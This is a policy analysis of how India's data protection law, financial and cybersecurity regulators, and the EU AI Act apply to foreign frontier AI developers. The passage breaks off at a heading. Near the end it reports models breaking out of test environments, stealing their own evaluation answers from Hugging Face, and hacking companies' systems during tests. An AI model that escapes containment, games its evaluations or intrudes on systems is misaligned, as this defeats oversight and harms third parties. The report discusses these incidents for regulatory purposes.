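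Some lawyers put each date a day later. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas counts from 14 November 2025, when the Gazette notifications came out.

MeitY tried to move faster. On 22 January 2026 it met Meta, Google, YouTube and Apple to propose bringing several provisions into force at once, including the government's power to demand information from companies, according to the Takshashila Institution (2026), a Bengaluru think tank. Storyboard18, a business news site, reported that the ministry also wanted to cut the deadline for companies from 18 months to 12. When the 12 months ended on 13 November 2026, only the consent manager provisions started. *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*, a September guide by the lawyer Bhumi Sharma, still gave 13 May 2027 as the date for the main rules. In October the government issued an order on data audits and on consent for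 children and people with disabilities. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes the order as a clarification.

So a frontier developer cannot yet breach any of the Act's main duties. Until May 2027, section 43A of the IT Act and the 2011 rules on sensitive personal data still apply, as Nishith Desai Associates explain. Section 43A lets people claim compensation from a company whose careless security causes them loss. The DPDP Act will repeal section 43A without creating a similar right to compensation, and fines under the new law will go to the government.

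### Duties and fines

From May 2027, a company will need a person's consent to process her data unless one of the Act's listed "legitimate uses" applies, such as a medical emergency or a court order. It must first give her a plain notice that itemises the data and states the purpose. It must delete the data when she withdraws consent or when the purpose ends, subject to minimum retention periods. To process the data of anyone under 18, the company must get a parent's verifiable consent.

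The rules set out security duties in more detail, requiring encryption or a similar technique, control over who can reach the data, logs that would reveal an intruder, and backups. After a breach, the company must tell each affected person and the Data Protection Board without delay, then give the Board a fuller account within 72 hours, including the cause and the remedy. Breaches include leaks, unauthorised processing and loss of access to data.

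| Breach of the Act | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Failing to take reasonable security safeguards | ₹250 crore |
| Failing to notify the Board or the people affected by a breach | ₹200 crore |
| Breaking the rules on children's data | ₹200 crore |
| Breaking the extra duties of the largest or most sensitive data holders | ₹150 crore |
| Most other breaches, such as processing data without consent | ₹50 crore |

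The Board may impose a fine only if it finds the breach "significant", and must consider factors such as gravity, repetition and what the company gained. The government can raise the maximum fines by notification, but to no more than double. The maximums do not rise with a company's turnover, so a developer would pay at most ₹50 crore (about $5 million) for training a model on data it had no right to use.

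### Reach abroad

Section 3 extends the Act to processing outside India if it is "in connection with any activity related to offering of goods or services" to people in India. The Act can therefore apply to a developer with no office or server in India. If a user in Pune signs up for an American company's chat app, the Act covers what the company does with her conversations, even if it processes them in California.

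The developer's position changes when it sells access to its model through a programming interface. Suppose a hospital in Chennai sends patients' notes to a foreign developer's model to be summarised. The hospital decides the purpose, so it is the data fiduciary. The developer is only a data processor, a firm that handles data on another's behalf. The Act places its duties on the hospital, which must have a contract with the developer that provides for security. If the developer kept the notes to train its next model, it would be deciding a purpose of its own and would probably become a data fiduciary too.

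Training is the hardest case for section 3. A developer could argue that it trained its model once, for the whole world, before offering it in India. The government could answer that "in connection with" is broad and that the company trained the model to sell it in India and elsewhere. I think the government has the stronger argument, at least if the developer already had Indian customers when it trained the model. No court can have ruled on this question, because section 3 is not yet in force.

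### Blocking a service under section 37

The Act has a sanction that does not depend on collecting money from a company abroad. Section 37 lets the government cut off the company's service in India, in these steps:

1. The Board fines the same data fiduciary on at least two occasions.
2. The Board writes to the central government, reports the fines, and advises it to block the service in the interests of the general public.
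3. The government gives the company a hearing.
4. If the government considers blocking necessary or expedient in the public interest, it records its reasons and orders an agency or an intermediary, such as an internet provider, to block public access to the information that lets the company serve people in India.
5. The intermediary must comply. If it does not, the government can refer it to the Board, which can fine it.

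The government cannot start this process until the Board has acted. The Board may take up to six months over each inquiry, with extensions of up to three months at a time. Two inquiries that began in May 2027 and ran the full six months would end in about November. The company could appeal against the Board's fines to a telecoms tribunal, which could cause further delay. The Act provides no such appeal against the blocking order, so the company would presumably have to challenge it in a High Court.

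India Code's text lists section 37 under both the first and last stages, so its start date is unclear. This hardly matters, because the Board cannot impose the two fines before May 2027.

Any two fines are enough for section 37 to apply, so a company could lose the Indian market over a late breach notice and a missing parental consent. But the government could not use section 37 against a developer, however dangerous its model, unless the developer had also mishandled personal data. The government has a separate power to block under the IT Act.

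### A model's life under the Act

#### Training on public data

Developers train language models on very large amounts of web text, much of it about real people. The Act does not apply to personal data that the person herself made public, or that somebody else had a legal duty to publish. The Act's example is a woman who blogs about her views.

The exemption depends on who published the data. If a woman writes on her blog that she has diabetes, a developer may copy the post. If her cousin mentions it on his blog, or a thief posts a clinic's records, the exemption does not apply. A developer that has copied billions of pages has no practical way to tell which data is exempt. Training a commercial model on scraped text fits none of the legitimate uses, and the developer cannot ask everybody mentioned on the web for consent.

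#### The research exemption

Developers will therefore look to section 17, which exempts processing from the whole Act if it is necessary for research, archiving or statistics. The exemption applies only if the company does not use the data to make a decision specific to the person concerned and follows standards in the rules. These include using no more data than necessary, making reasonable efforts to keep it accurate, and securing it.

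The Act does not define research or confine it to universities and non-profit bodies. A developer could say that training extracts statistical patterns from text and makes no decisions about anyone in it. Even if a bank later uses the model to reject a loan, the decision will usually be based on the applicant's own form. But the company is building a product for sale, and a court might think that treating that work as research would leave little of the Act's consent requirement. It could also doubt that a clinic's stolen records were "necessary". The developer's argument is respectable, but I don't expect a company to rely on it without some reassurance from MeitY.

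#### Conversations with users

Chats are easier to classify, because the user has an account and the company can ask for consent. That consent covers only what is necessary for the stated purpose. In the statute's example, a woman's agreement to give a telemedicine app her phone contacts is not valid consent, because the app does not need them to provide medical advice. By the same reasoning, a user who agrees to let a company process her questions to answer them has not agreed to their use in training. The company would have to name training as a purpose and ask for her consent to it.

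Users also enter other people's personal information. If a woman pastes her sister's medical report into a chatbot, her own use is exempt because it is for a personal purpose, but the company's use is not, and the sister has not consented.

The rules also require companies to keep personal data and logs of its processing for at least a year, even if the user deletes her account, so that the state can obtain them for security and certain other legal purposes. This could help investigators trace someone who misused a model, but it also reduces the privacy that the Act is supposed to protect.

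#### Memorised data and requests for erasure

Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text and can repeat them. If a chatbot gave a stranger somebody's phone number from a leaked database, that would look like an accidental disclosure, and the developer might have to notify the person and the Board. The Act would not apply to the number if it came from the person's own public web page.

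Individuals have a right to have their data corrected or erased only if they consented to the company processing it. The builder from Pune, whom a chatbot falsely described as a convicted fraudster, never gave the developer consent, so he cannot use this right to correct the answer. The woman whose cousin wrote about her diabetes cannot use it either. She could still complain to the Board that the company had no lawful ground for processing her data, which might lead to a fine.

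A user who did consent to training has the right to erasure but may get little from it. The company can delete her chats from its files, but it cannot easily remove their influence from a trained model without retraining. The Act does not address whether a model's weights contain personal data. It provides that withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, and a developer would cite this if she asked it to retrain.

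### A dangerous model that leaks nothing

Suppose a chatbot, at an attacker's request, writes a working program to lock a hospital's computers. The developer has broken no provision of the Act if it holds the attacker's account details with his consent and has encrypted them, and the chatbot has revealed nobody's data.

If an attacker uses a program written by an AI model to cut off a hospital's access to its patients' records, the hospital has suffered a personal data breach. It must notify every affected patient and the Data Protection Board, and it can be fined up to ₹250 crore if its safeguards were poor. The law therefore gives hospitals a reason to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks, but it gives the model's developer no reason to find out whether the model can write such programs.

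Of the four frontier safety duties, the Act comes closest to creating the duty to report incidents. Its 72-hour deadline, required report contents and large fine would suit a law on AI incidents, but they apply only when an incident involves personal data. A developer would not have to report that a model had escaped from a test environment unless the model had compromised personal data in the process. Even then, the duty might fall on whichever company held the data.

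The security rules protect personal data wherever the developer keeps it. They also protect model weights that are stored on the same systems, or that count as personal data because of what the model has memorised. Otherwise, someone could steal the weights of even a highly capable model without causing a breach under the Act.

The Act does not require developers to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities. Its closest equivalent to a duty to reduce risk is section 9, which forbids processing a child's data in a way "likely to cause any detrimental effect" on the child's well-being. A company whose chatbot stored what a teenager confided and used it to encourage self-harm might well break this ban, which carries a penalty of up to ₹200 crore. The government can exempt schools and clinics from the parental consent rule, but the exemptions in section 9 do not extend to this ban. The ban may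 be the Act's most important provision for AI products, although it does not address cyberweapons or biological weapons.

### Designating developers as significant data fiduciaries

The government can impose extra duties on any company it designates as a "significant data fiduciary". A law-firm article on Mondaq suggests that operators of AI systems could be among them, given the volume of data they handle and the potential risk to people's rights. Designation needs only a notification, and the duties would be the heaviest that Indian law places on a foreign developer:

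- It must appoint a data protection officer who is based in India and answers to the company's board of directors.
- Every twelve months it must carry out an impact assessment and an audit, and have the main findings sent to the Data Protection Board. It must also appoint an independent data auditor.
- It must check that its technical measures, "including algorithmic software", are unlikely to endanger the rights of the people whose data it processes.
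- It must keep in India any categories of personal data that the government specifies.

Those who want to stretch the Act can point to its grounds for designation, which go well beyond privacy to include the security of the state, public order and risk to electoral democracy. The Act also lets the government prescribe "other measures" for designated companies. *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 vs. the GDPR* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the Act "umbrella" legislation that sets only a high-level framework, which leaves much for rules to fill in. On this view, MeitY could designate the leading developers, treat their models as algorithmic software, and add model testing to the annual audit.

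The weakness is that the grounds for designation determine which companies have the extra duties but do not widen those duties. MeitY could designate a developer because its model threatened national security, and the developer would then have to assess how it handles personal data. The algorithmic check likewise covers software used to store, display or share personal data, and concerns the rights of the people the data describes, which are mostly rights to see, correct and erase it.

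The power to prescribe other measures is limited too. Those measures must be consistent with the Act, and rules must carry out the Act's purposes, which are about processing personal data. MeitY could reasonably require a designated developer to test whether its chatbot reveals memorised medical records, or whether strangers can trick it into disclosing another user's chats. A rule requiring tests of the chatbot's ability to work with pathogens would face the objection that defeated the fact-check unit in the Bombay High Court, that the government had gone further than Parliament allowed.

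Designation would also be a poor way to select companies for this purpose. A shopping site with 200 million customers holds far more Indian data than a developer that sells a highly capable model to a few hundred businesses, and the developer may be only a data processor for those businesses. The government could weaken the scheme too, since for five years after commencement it can exempt any class of data fiduciaries from any provision.

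Still, designating the developers with popular chat apps is worthwhile. An officer in India and a yearly report would give the government regular contact with companies that may otherwise have no legal presence there, even if the report covered only privacy.

### The Data Protection Board so far

The Board has existed in law since 13 November 2025 but apparently has had no members. The government set its membership at four and placed its head office in the Delhi region, according to *Data Protection Board of India* on the reference site DPDP Wiki. On 6 May 2026 MeitY advertised for a chairperson and four members. An official told Hindustan Times that the government had not finalised the appointments as of 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).

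By then the Board already had work to do. S. Krishnan of MeitY had launched a portal for companies that want to register as consent managers, and the Board must assess their applications, IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported. *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026) asked whether the Board was ready for these applications. Courts had also begun to refer litigants to the Board by August, according to *India's Data Protection Board: Established In Law, Absent In Fact* (Chaudhary, 2026). The Board has fined nobody because its power to fine starts in May 2027.

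Once it has members, the Board will have the powers of a civil court to summon witnesses and inspect documents. It could use them to find out how a foreign developer lost its users' chats. The Act calls the Board independent, but Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, argues that passing a law does not guarantee this. The government appoints members for two-year terms, which it can renew, and must approve the Board's hiring of staff. MeitY's top civil servant sits on the committee that recommends the chairperson and chairs the one that recommends the other members.

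## Can financial and cybersecurity regulators reach developers through their customers?

The Data Protection Board still has no members, while the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) and SEBI already have inspectors, long experience and the power to decide which firms may do business. Neither can order an American developer to test a model, but both can tell the Indian firms that buy the model what to demand from the seller. If enough customers demand the same thing, the developer has a commercial reason to provide it.

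Lawyers call the resulting contract terms flow-down clauses, because each buyer copies its own obligations into its agreement with the next supplier. Their effect depends on the regulator's power over the first buyer and each buyer's bargaining power over its supplier.

### Which instruments bind

The table sorts the main instruments by their force. AZB & Partners track most of them up to July 2026.

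| Instrument | Force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In Directions, 2022 | Binding | In force |
| SEBI regulations on AI, February 2025 | Binding | In force |
| RBI cyber directions for payment firms, November 2026 | Binding | In force for large and medium firms |
| RBI guidance on model risk, 2026 | Supervisory guidance | Final version issued on 3 December |
| SEBI consultation paper on AI, June 2025 | Proposal | Guidelines still in preparation |
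| RBI's FREE-AI report, August 2025 | 26 recommendations | Partly taken up in the model-risk guidance |
| Competition Commission's note on AI self-audits, March 2026 | Voluntary | No binding rule has followed |

SEBI's February 2025 regulations make a firm "solely responsible" for the AI it uses, whatever the scale of that use, according to Lexplosion's *SEBI issues guidelines on AI usage*. The firm must protect investors' data, make sure its tools comply with the law, and answer to investors for the consequences of any output it relies on. If a broker's AI assistant recommends an unsuitable fund, the client can therefore claim against the broker. The developer has a reason to improve the assistant only if the broker complains or takes its business elsewhere.

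SEBI can also find out which AI systems firms use. It has required brokers to report theirs since 2019, as it noted when it proposed the 2025 regulations. In April 2026 the National Stock Exchange was still enforcing the requirement, with a deadline and penalties, according to Chartered Secretary (2026), a professional journal.

The rest of SEBI's plans have moved slowly. In June 2025 it proposed that firms test AI away from live trading, check it for bias and tell clients when it affects them. It also proposed that firms use several AI providers to avoid depending on one, and that tools that do not directly affect customers face lighter rules, according to TaxGuru (2025), a tax and law website. SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in May 2026 that guidelines would come soon. He said so again on 15 November, adding that they would include mandatory disclosures and human supervision of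 critical decisions (Prokerala, *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets*, 2026). SEBI was still preparing them a week later, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

The Reserve Bank made more progress. A committee's FREE-AI (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI) report set out the seven principles that the national guidelines later adapted, along with non-binding recommendations. In June 2026 the bank published draft guidance on model risk, meaning the harm from a firm relying on a faulty or misused model. The draft covered far more than AI, and a spreadsheet that sets loan prices would count as a model. The bank issued the final version on 3 December and warned that further AI requirements may follow, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026).

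The Competition Commission's note encourages companies to check whether their AI tools, such as pricing software, could harm competition, and has little to do with safety. In health, the Indian Council of Medical Research's ethical guidelines call for bias checks, independent ethical review and a clear division of responsibility between developers and doctors. These are also guidance, and a hospital that buys a chatbot has no supervisor comparable to the Reserve Bank. Insurers do have a regulator, which requires them to oversee outsourced providers and encrypt confidential data but has no dedicated AI code, according to Tuli & Co's *AI Regulation In India* (2026).

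### Why a supervisor's advice carries more weight than a ministry's

A social media platform needs no licence from MeitY, and at worst it risks its safe harbour if it ignores a letter from the ministry. The Reserve Bank licenses and inspects banks. It can fine a bank, stop it from taking new customers or, in an extreme case, cancel its licence. A bank that ignores the Reserve Bank's advice will have to explain why at the next inspection.

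One small sign of this pressure is how the industry body DSCI summarised RBI's draft model-risk guidance. The draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), uses "should" almost everywhere. In its *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), DSCI told its members that firms "must" validate every vendor's model and that contracts "must" include audit rights. Compliance departments will probably also treat the recommendations as requirements.

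The Reserve Bank stated in its draft guidance that its binding directions prevail wherever the two conflict. To fine a bank over a model it bought, the Reserve Bank would have to identify a breach of a direction or a statute. A bank could argue that the word "should" in the guidance left it a choice, though few banks will want to argue that with their own supervisor.

### The 2026 response to AI that finds software flaws

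Attackers might use a model like Anthropic's Mythos to find a flaw in a bank's software before the bank repairs it. Three further responses followed CERT-In's warning in April 2026.

SEBI's advisory of 5 May told market firms to repair known flaws at once, keep an inventory of the interfaces that other software uses to connect to theirs, and consider the capabilities of AI models as a scenario in their risk assessments. It also set up a task force, cyber-suraksha.ai, to share threat intelligence. TaxGuru (2026) describes these measures as mandatory, while AZB & Partners class the document as an advisory. Both are partly right, because security audits were already compulsory under SEBI's cybersecurity framework, but the advice to plan for AI capabilities was new.

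CERT-In's voluntary blueprint of 25 May advised organisations, in three phases, to repair critical flaws within hours, list all their AI systems and prepare for deepfake impersonation. CERT-In could instead have issued binding directions, as it did in 2022, when it required organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. Those duties extend to AI systems in cloud services and financial technology, according to AK & Partners' *India's Multi‑Layered, Decentralised, And Principle‑Driven AI Governance Framework* (2026).

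The Reserve Bank went furthest. Nadkarni reports that in early June it gave banks and other firms until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their defences against frontier AI. A deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, confirmed on 5 June that the bank had issued advisories. Even if it is called an advisory, a supervisor's demand for a board-approved document by a fixed date is compulsory in practice.

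All three responses were about defence, and none placed any duty on model developers. Contracts could not have filled this gap. A bank can negotiate with the developer whose model it uses, but the contract governs only the service the bank receives. It does not cover an attacker's use of a model, even one from the same developer.

SEBI's advice may also have weakened the buyers' position. It recommended AI-assisted searches for flaws, which increases market firms' demand for the strongest models, and the American government partly controls who can use those models.

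### From the Reserve Bank to the developer

Suppose a bank in Mumbai uses an American developer's model to summarise loan applications, and rents the model through a cloud company with an Indian subsidiary.

The Reserve Bank has firm authority over the bank. Under the draft guidance, the bank is accountable for the assistant's results. It should do its own testing of the model, including with abnormal and hostile inputs, even if the seller provides certificates. Its board's risk committee should pay closer attention to models it buys than to others, and its staff should be able to override the assistant or switch it off. EconoTimes reports that the final version keeps the provisions on accountability, independent testing and human control.

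Under the draft, the bank's contract with the supplier should secure enough technical documentation for the bank to understand the model's design, assumptions and operation and to test it properly. The contract should also give both the bank and the Reserve Bank the right to audit the supplier, and let the bank leave without disruption. EconoTimes' account of the final version does not mention these terms.

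A cloud company that serves many Indian banks has good reason to agree, but it can only pass on what it has. Its agreement with the developer may entitle it to a technical summary and a security certificate, but not to the training records or full safety test results. The bank has no contract with the developer, and normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The bank could sue the cloud company for failing to provide documents, but the developer could stay out of the dispute.

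The Reserve Bank expected some suppliers to refuse. Under the draft, a bank whose provider does not disclose enough is to identify and reduce the resulting risks, for instance by limiting how it uses the model. This is sensible supervision of a bank, but the duty does not reach the developer, which can withhold the information and lose only part of a sale. The Mumbai bank might let the assistant summarise applications but not recommend decisions, and the developer would change nothing.

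The Reserve Bank has been stricter with software vendors. Its 5 November directions require payment firms, including card networks and the National Payments Corporation of India, to obtain the source code of critical applications they buy. If they cannot, they must arrange escrow, in which a third party holds a copy. Developers must also certify that the applications have no vulnerabilities, according to *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities* (Kawale, 2026). Small firms have until April 2028 to comply. A vendor that refuses could lose every large payment firm in India as a customer, which puts much more pressure on it than a bank's promise to use a product cautiously.

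The same terms would work badly for a frontier model. Nobody can honestly certify that a language model has no vulnerabilities, because attackers keep finding new ways to trick such models with hidden instructions. Putting the weights in escrow would create another copy that could be stolen, which works against the duty to secure them. The Reserve Bank could impose a binding condition on every buyer, as these directions do, but require test results and notice of incidents instead.

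### Bargaining power and its limits

Developers generally sell access on standard terms that usually cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. Suppose the broker from the earlier example paid a developer ₹2 lakh in a year, and its assistant's bad advice cost a client ₹10 lakh. The client could recover the whole loss from the broker, but under such a cap the broker could recover at most ₹2 lakh from the developer and would bear the other ₹8 lakh.

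India's largest banks could probably negotiate better terms, but a rural co-operative bank, which the Reserve Bank's guidance also covers, would have to accept the terms offered, buy from someone else or do without. Using several providers, as SEBI suggests, would help a firm keep working if one withdrew, but it would add little bargaining power if they all offered similar terms.

Instead of leaving customers to bargain, regulators could require the same clause in every contract, so that a developer could not avoid it by choosing less demanding customers. SEBI and the Reserve Bank could write the clause together, since some custodians and merchant bankers are also banks and answer to both, according to a SEBI circular on the National Stock Exchange's website. Buyers already have a template for asking what a product contains: the AI bill of materials, an inventory of an AI system's components,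 described in CERT-In's technical guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines are voluntary, but AZB & Partners say they influence what regulators expect of buyers.

Audit rights are less useful than they sound. A large supplier will often offer an outside auditor's report in place of an inspection, and a bank's auditors would not know how to judge a test of biological knowledge. The model may also change after the audit, and the Reserve Bank warned in the draft guidance of updates by providers that alter a model's behaviour or capabilities. A bank that tested a model in March needs to know if the developer replaces it in May. A clause requiring notice of changes might therefore be more useful than a right of inspection that the bank rarely exercises.

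Many users, such as students, software firms and political campaigns, have no such regulator to tell them what to demand from a model's developer, even when they use the same model as the Mumbai bank. A bank that downloads an open-weight model gets a licence but has no supplier to audit. In July 2023 the telecoms regulator proposed an independent statutory AI authority that would work across sectors, but the government has not created one.

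The government could extend the method through its own purchases without a new statute, because any buyer can set conditions in a tender. The Supreme Court's draft regulations on AI in courts, published in June 2026, would move toward this by requiring annual audits and an incident database for every AI system that a court uses, along with safeguards for dealing with vendors.

### What reaches the developer under each duty

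The Reserve Bank's draft guidance gives banks substantial work on **evaluation** and specifically mentions frontier models. But the Mumbai bank would test how the assistant handles loan applications, not whether the model can write a cyberweapon. Under the draft, a bank could still ask for a contract that requires the developer to hand over its own tests of dangerous capabilities, but the documentation the draft describes is for checking that a model suits the bank's purposes.

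The customer does most of the risk reduction. Human approval, usage limits and off-switches protect the bank's borrowers but don't change the model for anyone else.

**Incident reporting** is the most promising route. Payment firms must tell the Reserve Bank of cyber incidents within six hours of detecting them, and CERT-In's general deadline is the same. A firm cannot detect an incident in its supplier's systems unless the supplier tells it, so it has a strong reason to require prompt warning in the contract. Such a requirement would cover failures that affect the customer, but not a model's escape from a test environment abroad.

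Security clauses in contracts usually protect the customer's data, as the DPDP Act will require for personal data from May 2027. A developer may protect its model weights with the same controls, but the bank has little direct interest in preventing their theft, since a stolen copy would not disrupt its service.

### Evidence that would show the method works

The earliest sign that regulators are reaching developers through their customers would be a change in contracts. Developers or cloud companies might publish special terms for Indian financial firms that include audit rights for the Reserve Bank, notice of model changes or a deadline for reporting incidents. No frontier developer appears to have announced such terms in response to the 2026 instruments, though the final model-risk guidance is only a few days old. Terms that a company already offers to banks elsewhere would be weak evidence,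 because it may not have adopted them in response to Indian pressure.

A disclosed evaluation would count for more if a bank obtained test results that the developer had not made public and changed its plans because of them. Such results would probably stay confidential, so the Reserve Bank would have to report on them in aggregate, for instance by giving the number of banks that asked for documents, the number of suppliers that refused and what the banks did next. It could collect those figures the same way it collected the gap assessments in June.

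The clearest sign that Indian regulators can reach foreign developers through their customers would be a developer changing its practice after a customer was penalised. If the Reserve Bank fined a bank for relying on a model whose supplier had refused to provide documents, other banks would take the guidance more seriously. But the fine would show that the regulator can influence the developer, and not just the bank, only if the developer then released the documents rather than lose the customer.

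## What the EU's binding rules get from foreign developers

Indian regulators have to work through a developer's customers because no Indian law places safety duties on the developer. The European Union's AI Act does, so it is the obvious model for anyone who wants an Indian statute. Its duties on general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce them a year later, so its enforcement record covers only four months.

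### Duties on a developer with no European office

A developer comes under these rules when it places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this means supplying the model for distribution or use there as part of a business, whether or not anyone pays. The rules therefore cover a California company that trains a model in Texas and offers it as a free chatbot in Portugal.

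The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for every such developer. The developer must document the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and show the authorities the documents on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. A bank in Mumbai has to negotiate for the kind of information that a European software firm building on the same model is legally entitled to.

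The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would take less than twelve days to reach that threshold, so a large laboratory can reach it easily, but it is far beyond most start-ups. The Commission can revise the criteria by delegated act, the EU's counterpart to Indian rules made under a statute, and a developer can try to show that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold,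 as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains.

A threshold based on computing power can miss a small but dangerous model. The EU partly addresses this with a panel of 60 independent experts who can alert the Commission to a risk. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

For these models, Article 55 of the AI Act contains close equivalents of all four frontier safety duties. The table is based on the text of *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

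| Frontier safety duty | What Article 55 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | State-of-the-art testing, including attempts to make the model misbehave, with records | Which tests, and which results are unacceptable |
| Reduce | Assessing and mitigating systemic risks, including those that arise during development | How much risk may remain |
| Report | Telling the authorities about serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" | The number of hours or days |
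| Secure | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | What counts as adequate |

None of this requires a developer to get permission before a release, as MeitY's short-lived clause of March 2024 did.

#### The representative

A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, in writing, before putting a model on the market. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the developer has written its documentation and met its duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers the authorities. The authorities can write to the representative instead of the developer. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and immediately explain why to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models.

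Friedl (2025), also writing for Taylor Wessing, points out that EU laws on privacy, online platforms and medical devices require a representative too. The representative gives the Commission someone within its legal reach who has to produce the paperwork, though it does not hold the model weights and cannot run the tests.

Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to appoint a representative in the EU, document the model or inform companies that build on it. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A Chinese company that released a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations under such a licence would presumably need a representative in the EU.

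### From a conversation to a market ban

The Commission's powers run roughly in this order:

1. The AI Office holds "technical compliance dialogues" with the developer. The European Commission calls these its first tool of choice.
2. If talking is not enough, the Commission demands documents or information.
3. If the answers are insufficient, or the expert panel raises an alert, the Commission evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes.
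4. It asks the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It opens proceedings for a fine and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply.

The EU's power to evaluate models goes much further than anything in Indian law. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for any level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging so it cannot see which tests they ran. In India, the IndiaAI Safety Institute needs a developer's consent to test anything that ordinary customers cannot use.

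Even before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market if it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any developer with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in sales would risk €600 million, more than twenty times the highest fine for one breach under India's data protection law. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the substantive rules, withholding or falsifying information, ignoring a measure the Commission has asked for, and refusing access to a model. The Commission can fine a developer for withholding or falsifying information without first proving that its model is dangerous. The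 Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The Code of Practice

A developer cannot tell from words like "adequate" how to guard its weights. In July 2025 the Commission released a Code of Practice to supply the detail, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that do not sign must show the Commission that they meet the same duties by other adequate means. The Commission must also consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

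MeitY's draft Rule 3(4) would also use a binding law to give weight to a non-binding document. Under it, a platform would fail in its due diligence simply by departing from a ministry advisory, whereas a developer that departs from the EU code has not yet broken any rule and can argue that its own method is as good.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, as did Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada, according to the European Commission. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest of the code as "overreach", TechInformed reported. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). No Chinese developer was among the first signatories, and none appears on the Commission's later list.

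Meta refused to sign the code, but it did sign the Seoul commitments and the New Delhi commitments of February 2026, neither of which has a regulator behind it. Article 55 still applies to Meta. Like the main signatories, Meta published a fuller safety framework as European and American deadlines approached, so the law probably mattered more than whether a company signed the code, though nobody can say how much of the change was due to European rules.

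Most of what the EU has obtained through the code is not public. The Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the code and are implementing it, and that the AI Office has spent a year receiving information from them and discussing improvements. The AI Act keeps that information confidential, so outsiders can't check which practices improved. One visible result, reported by Pisonero Hernández, is that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission could compel it to. A company worried about a model's hacking abilities might have done that anyway.

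### The first test: agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment by using a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. The models then hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to steal the answers to their own evaluation, according to The Next Web. Days later Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

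Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. The briefings are the best sign so far that the duty to report incidents works, but they are not conclusive. Both companies also told the public, so the Commission would soon have heard about the incidents anyway.

The Commission's first reported use of its new powers came within weeks, when it asked selected developers, which it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said it had left out some companies with which it had already been in close dialogue (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).

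In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough. Without a comparable statute, India's Safety Institute would have had to rely on whatever the companies chose to send.

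Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission says the expert panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites the report and a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

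The Commission can already demand documents, test models and request changes without opening formal proceedings. It would need to open them to impose a fine, and doing so would force it to decide whether the AI Act covers what happened.

#### The research exemption

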